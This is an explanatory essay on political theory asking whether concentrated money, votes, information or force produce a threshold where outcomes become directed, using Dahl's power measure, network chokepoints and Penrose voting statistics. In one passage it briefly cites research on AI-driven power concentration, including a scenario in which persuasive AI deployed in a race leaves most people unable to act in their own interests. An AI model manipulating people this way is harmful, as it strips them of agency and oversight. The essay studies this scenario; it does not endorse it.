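# Does concentrated power have a threshold beyond which social outcomes are directed rather than emergent?

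## Directed and emergent outcomes, and what a threshold between them would be

Some social outcomes follow from a decision by one person or body. Others result from what many people do, without any of them having decided on the outcome. Prices can arise either way. In a town with a hundred market stalls, the going price of tomatoes depends on the harvest, what shoppers will pay and what stallholders see their neighbours charging. No stallholder sets it, and one who asked double would sell few tomatoes. If the government then decreed a price of two dollars a kilo and sent inspectors to enforce it, tomatoes would cost two dollars because a minister chose that figure, and they would cost three if she had chosen three.

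The decreed price is a directed outcome, meaning that if one actor or coordinated group had chosen a different outcome, that outcome would have happened instead. The market price is an emergent outcome. It results from many people's choices, but none of them chose it or could have changed it alone. Concentration is the share of a resource, such as money, votes, attention or force, that a few actors hold. It seems obvious that enough concentration can turn emergent outcomes into directed ones, but it is much less clear whether this happens gradually or at a threshold, a level at which a small further increase in concentration makes a large difference to who or what determines the outcome.

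The contrast between directed and emergent outcomes is old. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), Adam Ferguson wrote that nations stumble upon establishments that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". He was thinking of property and rank, and held that the first man to claim a field for his heirs did not foresee civil law, nor the first to follow a leader permanent subordination. Ferguson also distrusted the stories about founders of states. He thought Romulus and Lycurgus probably just took a leading part among people who already leaned towards the same institutions, and that posterity credited them with inventing practices already in use.

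Two centuries later the economist Friedrich Hayek, in *Kinds of Order in Society* (an essay reprinted in 1981), gave the contrast its modern form. In a made order, or organisation, somebody arranges the parts according to a plan, as in a firm or an army. A grown order, which Hayek more often called spontaneous, forms when many people follow similar rules while each responds to his or her own circumstances. Language and the market are examples. Hayek compared it to a crystal, because a chemist can create the conditions in which a crystal forms but cannot decide where each molecule will sit.

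The comparison matters because it leaves room for partial control. Hayek held that every complex society uses both principles. Firms are organisations inside a market, and the state is an organisation that enforces the law under which the market forms. A legislature that caps the price of tomatoes directs the upper limit and leaves everything below the cap to buyers and sellers. So it makes little sense to call a whole society directed or emergent, and the label has to go on one outcome, or one feature of an outcome, at a time. (Hayek's better-known claim, that no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, is about whether direction succeeds, which is a separate matter.)

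How an outcome came about does not settle whether it is good. People can starve in a famine because of prices that nobody chose, and a ministry can save lives by running a vaccination campaign. Hayek wrote that people's pursuit of income does not by itself ensure a beneficial order, and he granted that many human achievements rest on deliberate coordination. Norman Barry's *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* recounts that the Austrian economist Carl Menger went further, judging law by its usefulness and remarking that common law had often harmed the common good and that legislation had often improved it. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* criticizes Hayek for elsewhere moving from describing grown orders to preferring them. The criticism seems fair, at least as a warning about the vocabulary.

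### Testing whether one actor decides

Applying the distinction to real cases requires a way to tell whether an actor made a difference. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. By this test, a man on a street corner who "commands" all drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway, but a policeman who turns the same traffic down a side street does.

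Dahl turned the idea into a subtraction. Let p₁ be the probability of some response if A acts, and p₂ the probability of the same response if A does not act. The amount of A's power over that response is

M = p₁ − p₂.

In Dahl's example, the Senate votes for a tax increase with probability 0.4 if the President appeals for it on national television, and with probability 0.1 if he doesn't. M is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.3. The President has some power over the vote, but even with an appeal the bill is more likely to fail than pass. If the two probabilities are equal, M is zero and no power relation exists. M reaches its maximum of 1 when the response always follows the act and never happens without it. Dahl also required that the act come before the response and that there be some connection between the two people through which influence could travel.

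For the tomatoes, M is close to zero for every stallholder and close to 1 for a minister with enough inspectors. As a working test, an outcome is emergent if M is near zero for every actor and coordinated group, and directed if M is near 1 for one of them. The President's M of 0.3 lies in between, so being directed is a matter of degree.

M needs one adjustment before it can do this job, because Dahl defined it independently of intent. If a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the request reliably sends the boy swimming when he would otherwise have stayed, M is −1. The father has a strong effect and directs nothing. The same gap appears on a far larger scale. The sociologist Michael Mann, in *The Sources of Social Power* (third volume), writes that a small group of statesmen decided to go to war in 1914, and he calls the war a catastrophic mistake that brought disaster to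 most of the combatants. The war depended on a few men's choices, but the results were hardly what those men were after. To count as direction, then, the shift in probability has to run towards the actor's own aim. (Whether someone who could cause such a shift but never tries to should count as powerful is a further dispute.)

The test has a more serious problem when someone else is ready to do the same thing. Suppose a king's court wants a war as much as he does. If he orders it, war follows with probability 0.9. If he refuses, the court deposes him and his brother gives the order, so the probability is still about 0.9. M is therefore about zero, even though the king appears to have started the war. Mann acknowledges this difficulty, writing that to say A caused B is to say that B would not have occurred without A, unless some alternative cause was also present. Ferguson had much the same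 suspicion about Lycurgus.

M is correctly zero for the king, but that doesn't make the war emergent. Dahl's actors can be groups, offices or governments as well as individuals, so we can apply the test to the whole court as one actor. If the courtiers could together have kept the peace, M for the court may be close to 0.9. But it is hard to show that the court really is one actor. If each courtier backed the war only because he expected the others to, no single courtier could have stopped it and nobody planned it, so the war looks more like the market price than the decree.

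A more practical problem is that observers of real people usually see what happened and rarely see what would have happened otherwise. Dahl and two colleagues ranked the influence of 34 United States senators from 1946 to 1954 by comparing how often bills passed when each senator voted for them with how often they passed when he voted against them. Dahl pointed out that a senator with no influence would rank at the top if he correctly guessed how the majority would vote. He called this the problem of the chameleon. Similarly, a "satellite" who always copied the most powerful senator would rank as high as that senator. Detecting these cases requires observing what senators do before the vote, and Dahl doubted that many such records existed, even for a body as visible as the Senate. Observers can also credit the wrong person in a company. In another of Dahl's examples, the top officials instantly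 comply with a president's new policies, but every one of those policies came to him from the head of the sales department.

M also does not add up to a single score for how powerful someone is. Dahl asked whether his power to bring ten students to a Friday examination was greater than a police department's power to stop half the students near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought the question had no answer, because no valid scale combines the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability. In the Senate ranking, Millikin and Byrd were in the top group on tax and economic policy but in the bottom group on foreign policy. Dahl criticised a study of a Southern city for overlooking such differences between issues. The researchers had asked local leaders to name the ten people they would choose for a major project, and inferred from the answers that a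 small group ran the city. Because they had not asked separately about taxes, schools and new industry, they could not tell whether the same people prevailed on all three.

William Riker's *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964) describes a rival notion of power as the ability to restrict the range of outcomes. This notion fits vetoes and price caps better than Dahl's probabilities do, since someone who can only rule outcomes out has some control over the future without choosing it. Dahl's measure is still more useful for thresholds, mainly because it gives a quantity that can rise slowly or suddenly.

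### Holding power, coming by it and getting one's way

How much of a resource a person holds, how she came to hold it, and how well she can steer events with it are three separate facts. Someone who inherits every newspaper in a province holds a highly concentrated resource without having schemed to get it, and may not care what the papers print. A general who plotted for ten years to seize the treasury may find that prices keep rising whatever he orders.

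Arguments about concentrated power easily confuse one of these facts with another, partly because of the word "emergent". In *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* (2025), a set of notes on how AI might concentrate power, Rose Hadshar sorts the possibilities on a two-by-two grid. One axis is whether power ends up with humans or AI systems. The other is whether somebody sought the power or it became concentrated through "emergent" dynamics, which she decides by asking whether to imagine some actor consciously trying to bring the concentration about. She puts a cabal of politicians who spend ten years dismantling a democracy at the deliberate end. She puts a race near the other end, in which competitors deploy extremely persuasive AI before anyone has defences against it, and most people lose the ability to act in their own interests without anyone having planned it.

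Hadshar calls both axes spectrums and expects most scenarios to contain some of each. A commenter objected that the distinction fails because any system that survives has to gain control over its future, so every system seeks power, some more slowly than others. Hadshar conceded that "emergent dynamics" was "woolly" but did not accept that the axis was about time, since a deliberate plan can take a decade and an unplanned collapse a few months. She seems right to keep the distinction. If everything that survives counts as seeking power, the term doesn't distinguish one surviving system from another, whereas people can investigate whether somebody had a plan, even if the answer is often "partly".

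She uses "emergent" to describe how power gathers, whereas an emergent outcome concerns what happens afterwards. Power that gathers without a plan can still direct outcomes. One firm may end up with a whole market without anyone having planned it, and may then set the price as it likes.

### Four sources of power

Mann defines power much as Dahl does, as the capacity to get others to do things they would otherwise not do. He traces it to four sources, which Domhoff, in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, defines by the organisations behind them. Ideological power belongs to organisations concerned with meaning, norms and ritual, such as churches. Economic power comes from producing and distributing material goods, and military power from organised violence. Political power belongs to states, which regulate a territory. Many theorists treat armies as part of the state, but Mann keeps them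 separate, partly because armies have overthrown the governments they officially served.

Money, institutions, information and rules map onto these sources fairly well. Money is the most portable form of economic power. Control over information is mostly ideological power, since it affects what people believe and consider normal. Parliaments, courts and ministries are institutions of political power and make the rules, but a rule that many people would rather break needs to be backed by force, which is military power. The fit is loosest for information. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026), a proposal for AI governance, instead uses five categories (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical), two of which concern what people know and the stories they accept.

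Mann also distinguishes authoritative power, in which someone commands and others knowingly obey, from diffused power, which spreads without any command. Armies and states rely more on authoritative power, while markets and ideologies rely more on diffused power. People often experience market pressure as impersonal or even natural. This would suggest that outcomes in markets and public opinion usually start out emergent, while much of what armies and governments do is directed from the beginning.

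Mann's theory does not make clear whether a lead in one source of power should spread to the others. As Domhoff presents it, each kind of power can turn into any other. Money can become political influence, for example, and an army can take over a state. If conversion is easy, a modest lead in one source could grow into a lead in all of them. But Mann also holds that no source can determine the overall structure of a society by itself. A firm that controls an entire market still has to deal with a legislature, an army and its customers' beliefs.

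### The shape of the change

Whether there is a threshold depends on the shape of the curve when M is plotted against one actor's share of a resource. If one wholesaler sells tomatoes to some of the hundred stalls and circulates a price list, M is the chance that a stall charges the listed price, minus the chance that it would have charged exactly that price without the list. We assume the second chance is about zero.

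If the wholesaler's own customers follow the list and nobody else does, M equals the wholesaler's share of the trade. M then rises in proportion to that share, with no threshold.

Suppose instead that stallholders ignore the list while they can easily find another supplier. Each starts following the list at a different share of the trade. If most of those shares are near half, M stays low, rises steeply but smoothly around 50 percent, and then levels off.

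A true jump is more likely when stallholders watch one another. If each follows the list only after most of her neighbours do, a few extra followers can lead all the rest to follow, raising M from near 0 to near 1 while the wholesaler's share hardly changes. A threshold that arises because people react to one another is called a tipping point.

The jump may also be hard to undo. Once every stall follows the list, a stallholder who considers abandoning it sees nobody else doing so. Although the list took hold when the wholesaler's share reached 50 percent, stalls might keep following it until that share falls to 30 percent. This gap between the two thresholds is called hysteresis.

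The table gives invented values of M for each case. The steep row uses the logistic curve M = 1/(1 + e^(−20(s − 0.5))), where s is the wholesaler's share.

| Shape of the change | Share 20% | Share 40% | Share 60% | Share 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Steep but smooth | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Jump at 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Jump with hysteresis, share rising | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
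| Jump with hysteresis, share falling | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With noisy data, the steep curve would be hard to distinguish from the jump. For many purposes the difference would not matter, because in both cases the town moves from a market price to a price set by the wholesaler somewhere between 40 and 60 percent. Hysteresis matters more, but it can be observed only when someone's share falls, so studies that only track power as it becomes more concentrated cannot detect it.

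A jump in this sense need not be quick. The wholesaler could take thirty years to get from 49 to 51 percent. Historical accounts of sudden change therefore do not establish a threshold in concentration. Mann finds the "long stability-short rupture" model of history inadequate. In that model, institutions develop slowly along their own paths until a crisis forces them onto new ones. He objects that capitalism, nation-states and the rest each develop at their own rhythm and keep disturbing one another. Even if the model were right, the ruptures might come from wars and slumps that have little to do with how concentrated power is.

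There are still reasons to expect curves steeper than proportional. Hadshar lists several checks on the powerful, including law, elections, widely distributed wealth and military force, and ordinary access to information, and argues that losing one makes the others much easier to erode. Domhoff's summary of Mann describes a possible prehistoric case. People in early societies could discipline a would-be ruler through gossip, scorn, shunning and sometimes assassination, or leave for another group. Fixed structures of domination took hold only where farming on flooded river plains, with complementary networks close by, "caged" the population. That looks like a jump with hysteresis, since people who can no longer leave have lost one of their ways of keeping rulers weak. However, this account is reconstructed from archaeology, and M can't be measured for Bronze Age chiefs.

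## Having the capacity to steer and intending to steer

Writers on power disagree about whether someone who could change an outcome but never tries has power over it. Bertrand Russell, in *Power* (1938), defined power as "the production of intended effects". By that definition, a minister who could fix the price of tomatoes but leaves it to the market has no power over the price, because she has produced no intended effect. The sociologist Dennis Wrong, in *Power: Its Forms, Bases and Uses* (1979), kept Russell's emphasis on intention but described power as a capacity to produce intended and foreseen effects on others. Without the restriction to intended effects, almost every social contact would count as an exercise of power.

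The philosopher Peter Morriss argued in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987) that power is an ability, which exists whether or not anyone uses it. Someone who speaks Portuguese can still speak it while she is silent. Morriss called the mistake of equating a power with its use the "exercise fallacy". He also described a "vehicle fallacy", which equates a power with the resources behind it. A general with a thousand tanks and no fuel can't do much with them. For the same reason, a measure of concentration, such as a share of votes or wealth, doesn't by itself measure capacity.

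In the first edition of *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes defined power through cases in which A actually affects B against B's interests. In the second edition (2005), he called this a mistake, because power is a capacity that its holder may never need to use. The book is best known for its three "faces" of power, which Bahrami (2025) summarises as making decisions and controlling resources, setting the agenda, and shaping what people perceive and want. An unused capacity is easiest to overlook when it works through agendas and wants, because there is no vote to study on an issue that nobody dares raise. But anyone can allege hidden power, so the claim needs evidence about what would happen if the supposed holder acted.

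Steering takes both capacity and intention. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and allows for degrees of control. It gives the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because they cannot cook.

### Four combinations

The United States had both the capacity and the intention to steer when Donald Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, point out that many of the penalties fell on foreign firms that might have no presence in the United States, and that these penalties had force largely because of the country's importance in global finance. The government wanted to deter foreign firms from trading with Iran and was able to do so. It also wanted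 Iran to accept stricter nuclear limits but had less power to bring that about, and in 2019 Iran began to exceed the old agreement's limits on uranium enrichment.

Satellite navigation provides a case of capacity without intention. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately made the GPS signal for civilians less accurate than the military one. President Clinton then ordered this to stop, but the satellites in orbit kept the feature. A driver using GPS in 2003 therefore depended on the government's decision to leave the signal alone. Nothing about the signal would have told her whether the government had lost the ability to degrade it or had merely stopped using it. (Index funds raise a similar difficulty, since their managers hold a great many votes that they seldom use against company boards.)

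On 16 September 1992 the British government intended to keep the pound above its floor in the European Exchange Rate Mechanism but lacked the capacity to do so. The mechanism limited how far currencies could move against one another. The government raised interest rates from 10 to 12 percent, announced a further rise to 15 percent and spent billions from its reserves buying pounds, but it still had to leave the mechanism that evening.

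Sometimes nobody has either the capacity or the intention to steer a change. Nobody planned or could have ordered the change in how English speakers pronounced their long vowels between about 1400 and 1700, when "bite", which had sounded roughly like "beet", moved towards its modern sound.

### Pressure that nobody means to apply

The political scientist Charles Lindblom described a constraint on governments that works without anyone intending it. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) summarises his argument in "The Market as Prison" (1982) that many market reforms automatically bring punishment in the form of unemployment or a sluggish economy. Farrelly's example is a government that doubles the minimum wage overnight. Each employer works out what the new wage will cost, and some hire fewer people or move abroad. Unemployment rises and voters blame the government. Politicians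 can foresee this, so no party proposes the policy, even though no firm has threatened anybody.

Lindblom's explanation is that governments can't simply compel people to invest or hire workers, so they have to induce them. He concluded that the market "imprisons" policy-making and that no market society can achieve full democracy, although no democratic nation had arisen without a market either. The punishment varies in severity, and economists disagree about how many jobs a given rise in the minimum wage destroys. But the mechanism only requires politicians to expect the punishment, so it could work even where they are wrong.

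It would be a stretch to say that business is steering the government here. Firms respond to lower expected profits, and they can't easily redirect that response towards another aim. If investors wanted the government to recognise a certain foreign state, each would have to give up profitable projects to apply pressure, and most would leave that to the others. Dahl's measure, M, is near zero for every firm. The missing reform is an emergent outcome, even though it reliably suits investors.

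Concentration can change this, because a single large employer could use the threat of leaving for any purpose. Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes discusses at length, compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, adopted air pollution controls in 1949. Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated, waited until 1962. Crenson found little open lobbying by U.S. Steel and attributed much of the delay to its reputation for power, which discouraged people from raising the issue. He thought Gary's stronger party organisation also contributed. Claims about unused capacity need this kind of evidence, although two cities are a weak basis for a general rule.

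### Capacity built for another purpose

People can also create a means of control while trying to do something else. In the early 1970s, banks still sent payment instructions abroad by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed its own messaging system and hoped to sell it to other banks. Farrell and Newman recount that European banks and American competitors worried about depending on it. A group of them therefore founded a cooperative system, SWIFT, in 1973, and it carried its first message in 1977. They put its headquarters near Brussels to avoid the rivalry between New York and London.

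Banks built SWIFT partly to avoid depending on one company, but each bank that joined made it more useful to the others, and nearly all large banks came to depend on it. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and by 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did. SWIFT had refused to admit the French post office, La Poste, saying it was not a traditional bank. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopolistic position and had to follow an open-access model. This attempt to deal with SWIFT's dominance added to it, because still more institutions then joined and came to depend on the system.

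Farrell and Newman argue that new members of many networks tend to connect to whichever node already has the most connections, and the best-connected nodes become hubs. A rival to an established hub has to be better and also persuade many users to move together. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

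A state with a hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States and its allies could use SWIFT both to gather information and to cut countries off, as long as they agreed. The internet is also concentrated, since roughly 300 cables carry 97 percent of intercontinental traffic. There the United States could compel companies to hand over information, but it lacked the domestic institutions to require them to cut other countries off. The same degree of concentration can therefore give a state different capacities, depending on its laws.

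Other states may respond to a capacity before anyone uses it. Farrell and Newman cite historians who found that, before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly over the communications infrastructure of international trade and planned to use it to disrupt enemy economies. Germany tried to develop wireless technology to bypass the British cables.

Being shut out of SWIFT would have been a nuisance in 1977, when banks could still use telex, but far worse by 2000, when nearly all major financial institutions used the network. The capacity to do serious harm by exclusion grew even though the founders had only wanted efficient messaging. Farrell and Newman don't estimate how much harm exclusion would have done at each level of membership, so we can't tell from their history whether this capacity rose gradually or jumped.

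### Plans without the means to carry them out

Hubs like SWIFT can form by accident, so it is risky to infer a plan just because somebody benefits. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper criticised what he called the "conspiracy theory of society", the belief that one explains a war or a shortage by finding the people who wanted it. He granted that conspiracies happen but argued that they seldom achieve their aims, because other people respond to what the conspirators do and every action has unintended effects. For example, a man who urgently wants a house does not want prices to rise, but he pushes them up by entering the market as a buyer.

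Plans may succeed more often as the planners gain resources, so Popper's reply does not prove that powerful people rarely get their way. But his example of the house buyer suggests why resources alone may not help. A buyer who wants a hundred houses raises prices more than a buyer who wants one, even though he doesn't want prices to rise, so his greater wealth increases his effect on the market without giving him control of it.

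In "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936), Robert Merton identified several causes of unforeseen consequences. People act in ignorance or make errors, often by repeating what worked before in circumstances that have changed. Some want an immediate result so much that they ignore later ones, and some feel bound by their values to act whatever the consequences. A public prediction can also change the behaviour it describes. Marx had predicted that wealth would concentrate in ever fewer hands while the masses grew poorer. In Merton's account, socialists spread this message, workers organised, and their organisations slowed the process Marx had forecast.

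Merton also saw that intentions are hard to establish afterwards, because people claim to have wanted whatever happened. His example was a rider who was thrown by his horse and declared that he was simply dismounting. A ruler who takes credit for an economic boom may be doing the same.

### Whether capacity alone matters

If intentions are so hard to establish, one could ignore them and ask only what people are able to do. Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, set out in *Republicanism* (1997) and *On the People's Terms* (2012), comes close to this. His central example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. Nobody interferes with the slave, but he acts only with the master's permission, so Pettit holds that the master dominates him. Domination in this sense is having the power to interfere in someone's choices when that person does not control how the power is used. If a man gives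 a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it only at a day's notice, she doesn't dominate him by refusing to return it sooner, because she is restricting him on his own terms.

Pettit holds that the master's goodwill makes no difference, because he could lose it, and that only an external check on his power would free the slave. Ian Carter and others who define freedom as the absence of interference reply that freedom depends on how probable interference is. Pettit has a good answer, which is that the slave has reason to flatter his master even if punishment is unlikely. But power over others is not always objectionable. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses Amy Allen's example of a basketball coach who decides how the players train and who plays where, but does so with their consent and for their benefit.

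Thomas Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that if having the power to coerce someone is enough to dominate them, even if it is never used, then everybody is always dominated. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could coerce him together, though none could do it alone. If one master wants to coerce him and the other two refuse, he depends on neither of the two changing her mind. Simpson thinks the slave is still at their mercy even if all three are benevolent, since he would still do well to stay on good terms with them. The same is true of anyone whose neighbours could overpower him by joining forces, and even kings and generals are vulnerable to a large enough group.

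Pettit could answer that only individuals and organised bodies can dominate people. The philosopher Niko Kolodny suggested a test that would support him. An agent passes the test if interference would happen when that agent wanted to interfere and everyone else's will was held fixed as far as possible. When all three masters are benevolent, none of them passes, so none dominates the slave.

Simpson replies that Pettit can't consistently rely on this test. Pettit says citizens are free from domination by their government because together they could resist it, and in the last resort overthrow it. No single citizen could do that, so by Kolodny's test nobody has the power to overthrow the government. Simpson adds the example of a missile launch that requires a president, a defence minister and a military chief to turn their keys at the same moment. The three clearly have the power to launch the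 missile together, though none of them can do it alone. Simpson therefore proposes a further test, under which a set of people has the power to do whatever they could do by coordinating if they all wanted to. If Pettit accepts this test, he can say that citizens are able to restrain their government, but he must also say that a crowd of neighbours dominates each citizen. Rejecting the test would commit him to saying that the government dominates them.

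Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, reply that Simpson leaves out how hard it is to coordinate. In their model, two people can stop a third from doing something only if both contribute. Suppose contributing takes 3 units of welfare from each of them, and success gives each 10 (the numbers are invented). If both contribute, each is better off by 7, but if only one does, he loses 3 and achieves nothing. Each therefore has good reason to do what he expects the other to do, so the expectation that both will contribute can sustain itself, and so can the expectation that neither will.

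If two people each expect the other to do nothing, raising the gain from 10 to 1,000 doesn't change what they do, because contributing alone still achieves nothing. Ingham and Lovett conclude that a group has an ability only if its members would act together when each cared enough about the result. Strangers outside a restaurant could in principle bar someone from entering, but in practice they don't have that ability as a group. Joint owners of a business may well have abilities as a group, and so may citizens in a well-ordered republic.

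They add a condition: an ability that somebody has amounts to domination only if people would behave differently once it was publicly certain that it wouldn't be used. For example, a woman's housemate could lock her in, but would face a long prison sentence for it. If everybody learned for certain that the housemate would never do this, and knew that everyone else had learned it too, nobody would behave any differently, so the possibility can be ignored. A husband's legal right to forbid his wife to work is different. Even if she is sure that he won't use it, employers who don't know this may hesitate to recruit her, and she may then see little point in training. Public certainty that he won't use the right would change what people do, so his unused power counts as domination.

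This reply seems to answer Simpson's claim that everyone is always dominated, but it makes a group's ability depend on expectations, which can change quickly. If the two people in the model come to trust each other, they could gain an ability overnight with no change in their money or strength. The same reasoning helps explain why concentration matters. In a competitive market, all the sellers together could put a product out of a customer's reach by cutting output, but no seller would cut output alone. A monopolist with the same total output could do it without anyone's cooperation.

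### Measuring capacity without intention

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of capacity in 2005 that makes no reference to anyone's aims. They called it empowerment, and it is the largest amount of information that an actor's choice of action can carry into a later state of the world. They developed it for artificial agents, and counted only those differences that the agent's own sensors could later register. In symbols,

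E = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A).

A is the action and S′ the later state. H(S′) is the uncertainty about the later state before anyone knows the action, and H(S′|A) is the uncertainty left once the action is known. The difference is how much knowing the action reduces that uncertainty. "Max" means the actor chooses among the actions with whatever frequencies make this difference largest. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

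If the result of every action is certain, H(S′|A) is zero and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct results. Four actions give log₂ 4 = 2 bits if they lead to four distinct results, log₂ 2 = 1 bit if they lead to only two, and log₂ 1 = 0 bits if none of them changes anything.

The two-result case shows why the maximum matters. If three of the four actions lead to war and one leads to peace, an actor who picks all four equally often produces peace a quarter of the time, which gives only 0.81 bits. The actor reaches the full 1 bit by choosing the peaceful action half the time.

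Uncertain results lower empowerment. In Dahl's example of the President's televised appeal, it is only about 0.09 bits out of a possible 1. The father whose son goes swimming when asked to mow the lawn has a full bit. He can get either result by speaking or keeping quiet, and he fails to direct the boy only because he hasn't noticed how the boy responds.

Empowerment doesn't measure how much the results matter. Someone who can choose among four colours of wallpaper has 2 bits of empowerment, more than the 1 bit of someone who can start or prevent a war. Applying the measure to a whole society would also require a model of how everyone would respond to actions that nobody has yet taken. It is useful here mainly for showing that the capacity to steer can have a definite size even when nobody intends to use it.

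Suppose the tomato wholesaler from the earlier example can circulate any of four price lists. While the stallholders ignore him, every list leads to the same market price, and his empowerment over the price is zero. If they all start to follow him once he has half the trade, each list produces a different price, and his empowerment jumps to 2 bits. But if he keeps listing the price the stalls would have charged anyway, shoppers pay what they paid before and can't tell from anything they see that he has crossed a threshold.

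Suppose the owner of a business could double his price but doesn't, and ten years later his daughter inherits the business and does. Someone who looked only at prices would think the business gained this power when she took over, but only the intention was new. Similarly, GPS accuracy improved suddenly in May 2000 because the US president ordered the government to stop degrading the signal, though it could still do so. A threshold in concentration is therefore a threshold in what someone could do, and a record of what people did can miss it or put it in the wrong year.

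## Votes: how large a bloc must be to decide the outcome

A group that holds 51 percent of the votes and always votes together wins every decision that needs a simple majority. In "The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting" (1946), Lionel Penrose showed that a far smaller group can win nearly every time if nobody else is organised. He imagined a "resolute" bloc whose members always vote together, and an "indifferent" crowd in which each person is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of everyone else. Under these conditions, a bloc about as large as the square root of the electorate has great influence.

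If each yes from the crowd counts as +1 and each no as −1, the crowd's margin is the sum of its votes. Each vote has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The variances of independent votes add up, so the margin of n voters has a variance of n and a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of √n. For a crowd of 1,000,000, the standard deviation is 1,000 votes. The yes and no votes nearly cancel out, so a small bloc can outweigh the remaining margin.

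A bloc of b voters loses only if the crowd's margin against it is larger than b. For a large crowd the margin follows a normal curve, so

P(bloc wins) = Φ(b/√n),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls below a point x standard deviations above its average. A bloc of 1,000 wins about 84 percent of the time, a bloc of 2,000 about 98 percent and a bloc of 3,000 about 99.9 percent. Those 3,000 people are 0.3 percent of the electorate.

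Dahl's M, here the difference that the bloc's vote makes to a motion's chance of passing, is 2Φ(b/√n) − 1, or 0.68, 0.95 and 0.997 for the three blocs. M rises fastest when the bloc is smallest and then levels off, so even a very small bloc has some effect. Unlike a committed minority whose example spreads, the bloc persuades nobody and only has to vote together. If a tenth of the 3,000 defect to the other side, the bloc's net weight falls to 2,400, and it still wins about 99 percent of the time.

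### When the other voters move together

Real voters read the same news and live through the same recessions. Suppose these shared influences shift the crowd's vote share up or down, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A 2-point shift means 20,000 of the million voters switch sides, which changes the margin by 40,000. The random scatter of individual votes adds almost nothing to this, so the margin's standard deviation is about 40,000 instead of 1,000. The bloc of 3,000 now wins only about 53 percent of the time. A bloc needs 40,000 members to win 84 percent of the time and about 120,000 to win 99.9 percent of the time.

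The difference grows with the electorate. Among 100 million independent voters, a bloc of 10,000 (0.01 percent) would win 84 percent of the time. With the same 2-point shared mood, it would need 4 million members (again about 4 percent) to win as often. This is because independent votes cancel out more completely as the electorate grows, while a shared mood still moves everyone in the same direction. How large a bloc must be to dominate therefore depends on how much the other voters move together.

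A steady lean among the other voters instead creates a steep threshold. If each member of the original crowd votes independently but has a 51 percent chance of opposing the bloc, the crowd's average margin against it is 20,000, with a standard deviation of 1,000. A bloc of 18,000 wins about 2 percent of the time, and a bloc of 22,000 wins about 98 percent of the time. Anyone with a good opinion poll could work out where the threshold lies.

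Penrose knew that people do not vote at random. Felsenthal and Machover quote his defence of assuming they do, which was that an elected representative's future decisions are hard to predict, so voting is more random than it appears to the voter. But each vote can be unpredictable without being independent of the others. An observer may have no idea which way public opinion will move and still expect most voters to move with it.

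It can also be hard to predict who will form a bloc. Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the Constitutional Convention of 1787, feared that each state's representatives would vote together and that the large states would combine against the small ones. Felsenthal and Machover recount that, in practice, representatives divided much more by party, region and economic interest.

### Two power indices

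When blocs differ in size, as they often do, their shares of the vote can be a poor guide to their influence. Kurz (2018), in *A note on limit results for the Penrose-Banzhaf index*, gives the example of a company whose four shareholders hold 42, 40, 9 and 9 percent. The largest shareholder can win with any one of the others, and the other three can win without the largest only if they all vote together. The holder of 40 percent therefore has the same influence as a holder of 9 percent.

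A power index measures how often a voter's vote decides the result under a given voting rule. The Penrose-Banzhaf index is the probability that a voter can change the result when everyone else votes by tossing a fair coin. (The American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented Penrose's approach in 1965.) In Kurz's company it is 0.75 for the largest shareholder and 0.25 for each of the others, the same as their values of M. Analysts often divide each figure by the total to get the normalised index, which here is 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The normalised index is a voter's share of all the influence in the body, not a probability.

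If the largest shareholder buys another 5 percent from the second largest, her M stays at 0.75 because the other three can still outvote her together. If she instead buys all of one 9 percent holding, she has 51 percent and her M rises to 1. A voter can also lose power while gaining votes. *Voting in the European Union* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2004) describes a model parliament in which four parties have 42, 24, 20 and 14 percent of the seats. The second party then breaks up and its members join the other three, which now have 54, 26 and 20 percent. The third party has grown from 20 to 26 percent but lost all its influence, because the largest party can now pass anything alone.

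Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed another index in 1954. In their model, voters join a coalition one at a time in random order, and the voter who first gives the coalition enough votes to win is pivotal. A voter's Shapley-Shubik index is the fraction of all possible orders in which that voter is pivotal. For the company Kurz describes, it gives the same result as the normalised Penrose-Banzhaf index.

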